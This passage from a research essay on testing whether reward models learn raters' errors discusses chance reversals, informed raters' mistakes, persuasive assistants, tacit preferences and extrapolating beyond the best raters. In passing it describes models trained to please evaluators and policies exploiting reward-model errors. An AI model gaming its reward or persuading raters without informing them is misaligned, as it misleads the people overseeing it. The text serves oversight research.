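A more serious problem is that some of the opposite winners are due to chance. On those pairs, the reward model is equally likely to side with either group. If a share $c$ of the qualifying pairs are chance reversals and the model sides with the limited raters on a share $s$ of the rest, the observed share is

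$$\tfrac{1}{2}c + (1-c)\,s.$$

With $c$ at 40% and $s$ at 90%, the observed share is 74%, so chance makes the model look less biased than it is. If every reversal were due to chance, the share would be 50% whatever the model had learned. Two new raters from each pool could judge the 265 pairs again to show how many reversals repeat. That would take 1,060 judgements, compared with nearly 42,000 in the original dataset.

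The reward model's tendency may also come from pretraining, since language models might favour confident text before they are trained on any labels. A second reward model, trained on the informed raters' labels for the same pairs, would provide a baseline. If the first model agrees with the limited raters on 70% of qualifying pairs and the second does on 45%, the choice of labels accounts for 25 points. If both agree with them on 70%, better-informed raters would not have helped, and the developers should look for the cause in the model.

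The test requires much less labeling on tasks with known answers, because only the limited raters need to label the responses and they may be wrong far more often. Wen and colleagues' evaluators misjudged about 40% of answers even before the models were trained to please them. If limited raters chose the wrong response in 40% of comparisons, 1,000 comparisons would yield 400 useful pairs.

### When the informed raters are wrong

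Informed raters also make mistakes. Suppose that limited raters choose correctly 60% of the time, informed raters 90%, and their errors are independent. Only the informed raters are right on 36% of comparisons, and only the limited raters on 6%. The informed raters are therefore right in 36 of every 42 disagreements, or 86%. Even a perfect reward model would side with the limited raters in the other 14% of disagreements, so researchers should compare their model's rate with 14%, not zero.

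Shared errors do more damage because the test doesn't detect them. In the same example, both groups choose the wrong response on 4% of comparisons, and nobody examines those because the groups agree. If the informed raters were wrong only where the limited raters were also wrong, both groups would be wrong on 10% of comparisons. The informed raters would then be right in every disagreement, but the test would still miss a quarter of the limited raters' errors. A machine-checked answer or a later outcome might reveal them.

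### When help misleads

An assistant that helps raters may persuade them without informing them. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, access to the model raised participants' average confidence on exam questions from 54% to 80%. When the group's weighted vote reached the top of the confidence scale, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted plausible false claims because they had few ways to check them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that, in studies of people working with AI, the benefits depended heavily on the task.

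One precaution is to have raters commit to an answer before they get any help. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams of people and AI did worse when the AI gave its answer first. Their own participants found it useful to ask the model for separate facts before asking it the full question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them.

Researchers can also measure persuasion directly on questions with known answers. They could give half of the raters an assistant that argues for the correct response and the other half one that argues for the wrong response. If raters move towards the correct response with the first assistant and don't move with the second, they are probably evaluating the arguments. If they move equally far with both, the assistant's help is no use for getting better labels, even if it makes raters more confident. Either result would apply only to assistants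 about as persuasive as those tested.

### What checked answers leave out

A computer can verify that a proof is valid, but not whether a mathematician would prefer it to another valid proof. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of people's preferences can be put into explicit criteria. They collected 317 million real-world judgements, such as votes, prizes and acceptance decisions, on 2.8 million texts. They compared models trained directly on these judgements with models restricted to programs and written criteria. Even in mathematics, the best criteria they could find did not capture 8% to 26% of the shared preference that a model could learn from the judgements, depending on the task.

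Spangher and colleagues say that they measured a gap in prediction and have not shown that it consists of unspoken knowledge. But the result suggests that a reward model could score perfectly on machine-checked answers and still miss much of what people care about. Many other comparisons involve no fact that could be checked later. For example, learning how long each of two patients lived would not settle which of them should have received the kidney.

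On questions of value, developers can still use crossed raters, relabelling after study and yearly relabelling, because these designs measure how choices differ without assuming that one choice is correct. A reward model that matches uninformed raters' choices on such a question has failed to predict what people choose when they know more. This is an error only if the developers chose informed approval as the target standard.

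### Extrapolating beyond the best raters

All six designs need a source of better labels than the limited raters can provide, so none of them works for comparisons that nobody can judge. Researchers can reduce the number of such comparisons by asking specialists to rule out wrong responses. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) observes that experts specialise more narrowly as tasks get harder. A cardiologist may be unable to say which of several diagnoses is right but certain that one of them is wrong. If a specialist can rule out one of two responses, the comparison has a usable label even though nobody can confirm that the other response is right.

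For the comparisons that remain, researchers can only extrapolate. One way is to vary the raters' competence, for instance by giving randomly assigned groups three minutes, half an hour, a day or a week with the same comparisons. For each group except the last, researchers would train a reward model on its labels and find the pairs on which the group with the next longest time chose the opposite winner. The share of those pairs on which the reward model agrees with the better-informed group shows whether it has learned something better than its own labels. Clymer and colleagues also extrapolate from cases people can check to cases they can't, but varying the raters' competence would give a trend instead of a single result.

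Suppose the shares are 70% for the model trained on three-minute labels, 68% for half-hour labels and 66% for day-long labels. Extrapolating in a straight line gives 64% for a model trained on the week-long labels and judged against raters better than any who exist. This assumes that nothing changes at the top of the scale, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

The reward model may be a human simulator, like the one in the latent-knowledge argument, that predicts what a more careful person would say. It would then agree with the better-informed group at every step, but the share of cases in which it agrees with the better-informed answer could fall abruptly beyond the best raters, where there is no better-informed person to predict.

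Competence may also not form a single scale. A week may be enough to find a calculation error but not to acquire the background needed to see that an assumption is false. The errors that survive a week of checking would then differ in kind from those that survive half an hour, and the trend would describe the wrong kind. The reward model may also lack the knowledge to judge the hardest comparisons, so its rankings of them would drift towards chance even if it had learned the right rule. If developers train a policy against the reward model, the policy may find responses that exploit errors that were rare in the graded comparisons.

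Researchers can partly check this by leaving out the most competent group of raters, predicting its result from the other groups, and comparing the prediction with the actual result. Repeating this in several fields would show how often such predictions fail, but only at levels of competence that people can reach. Formal proofs allow a test slightly beyond that range. Mathematicians could spend a week comparing two proofs so difficult that their choices were little better than guesses, and Lean could then check the proofs. If reward models trained on the mathematicians' easier judgements ranked those proofs correctly, that would be direct evidence that the models can succeed beyond the level of the best human raters. Applying this evidence to medical advice or public policy would require further extrapolation, because correct answers in mathematics are exact.
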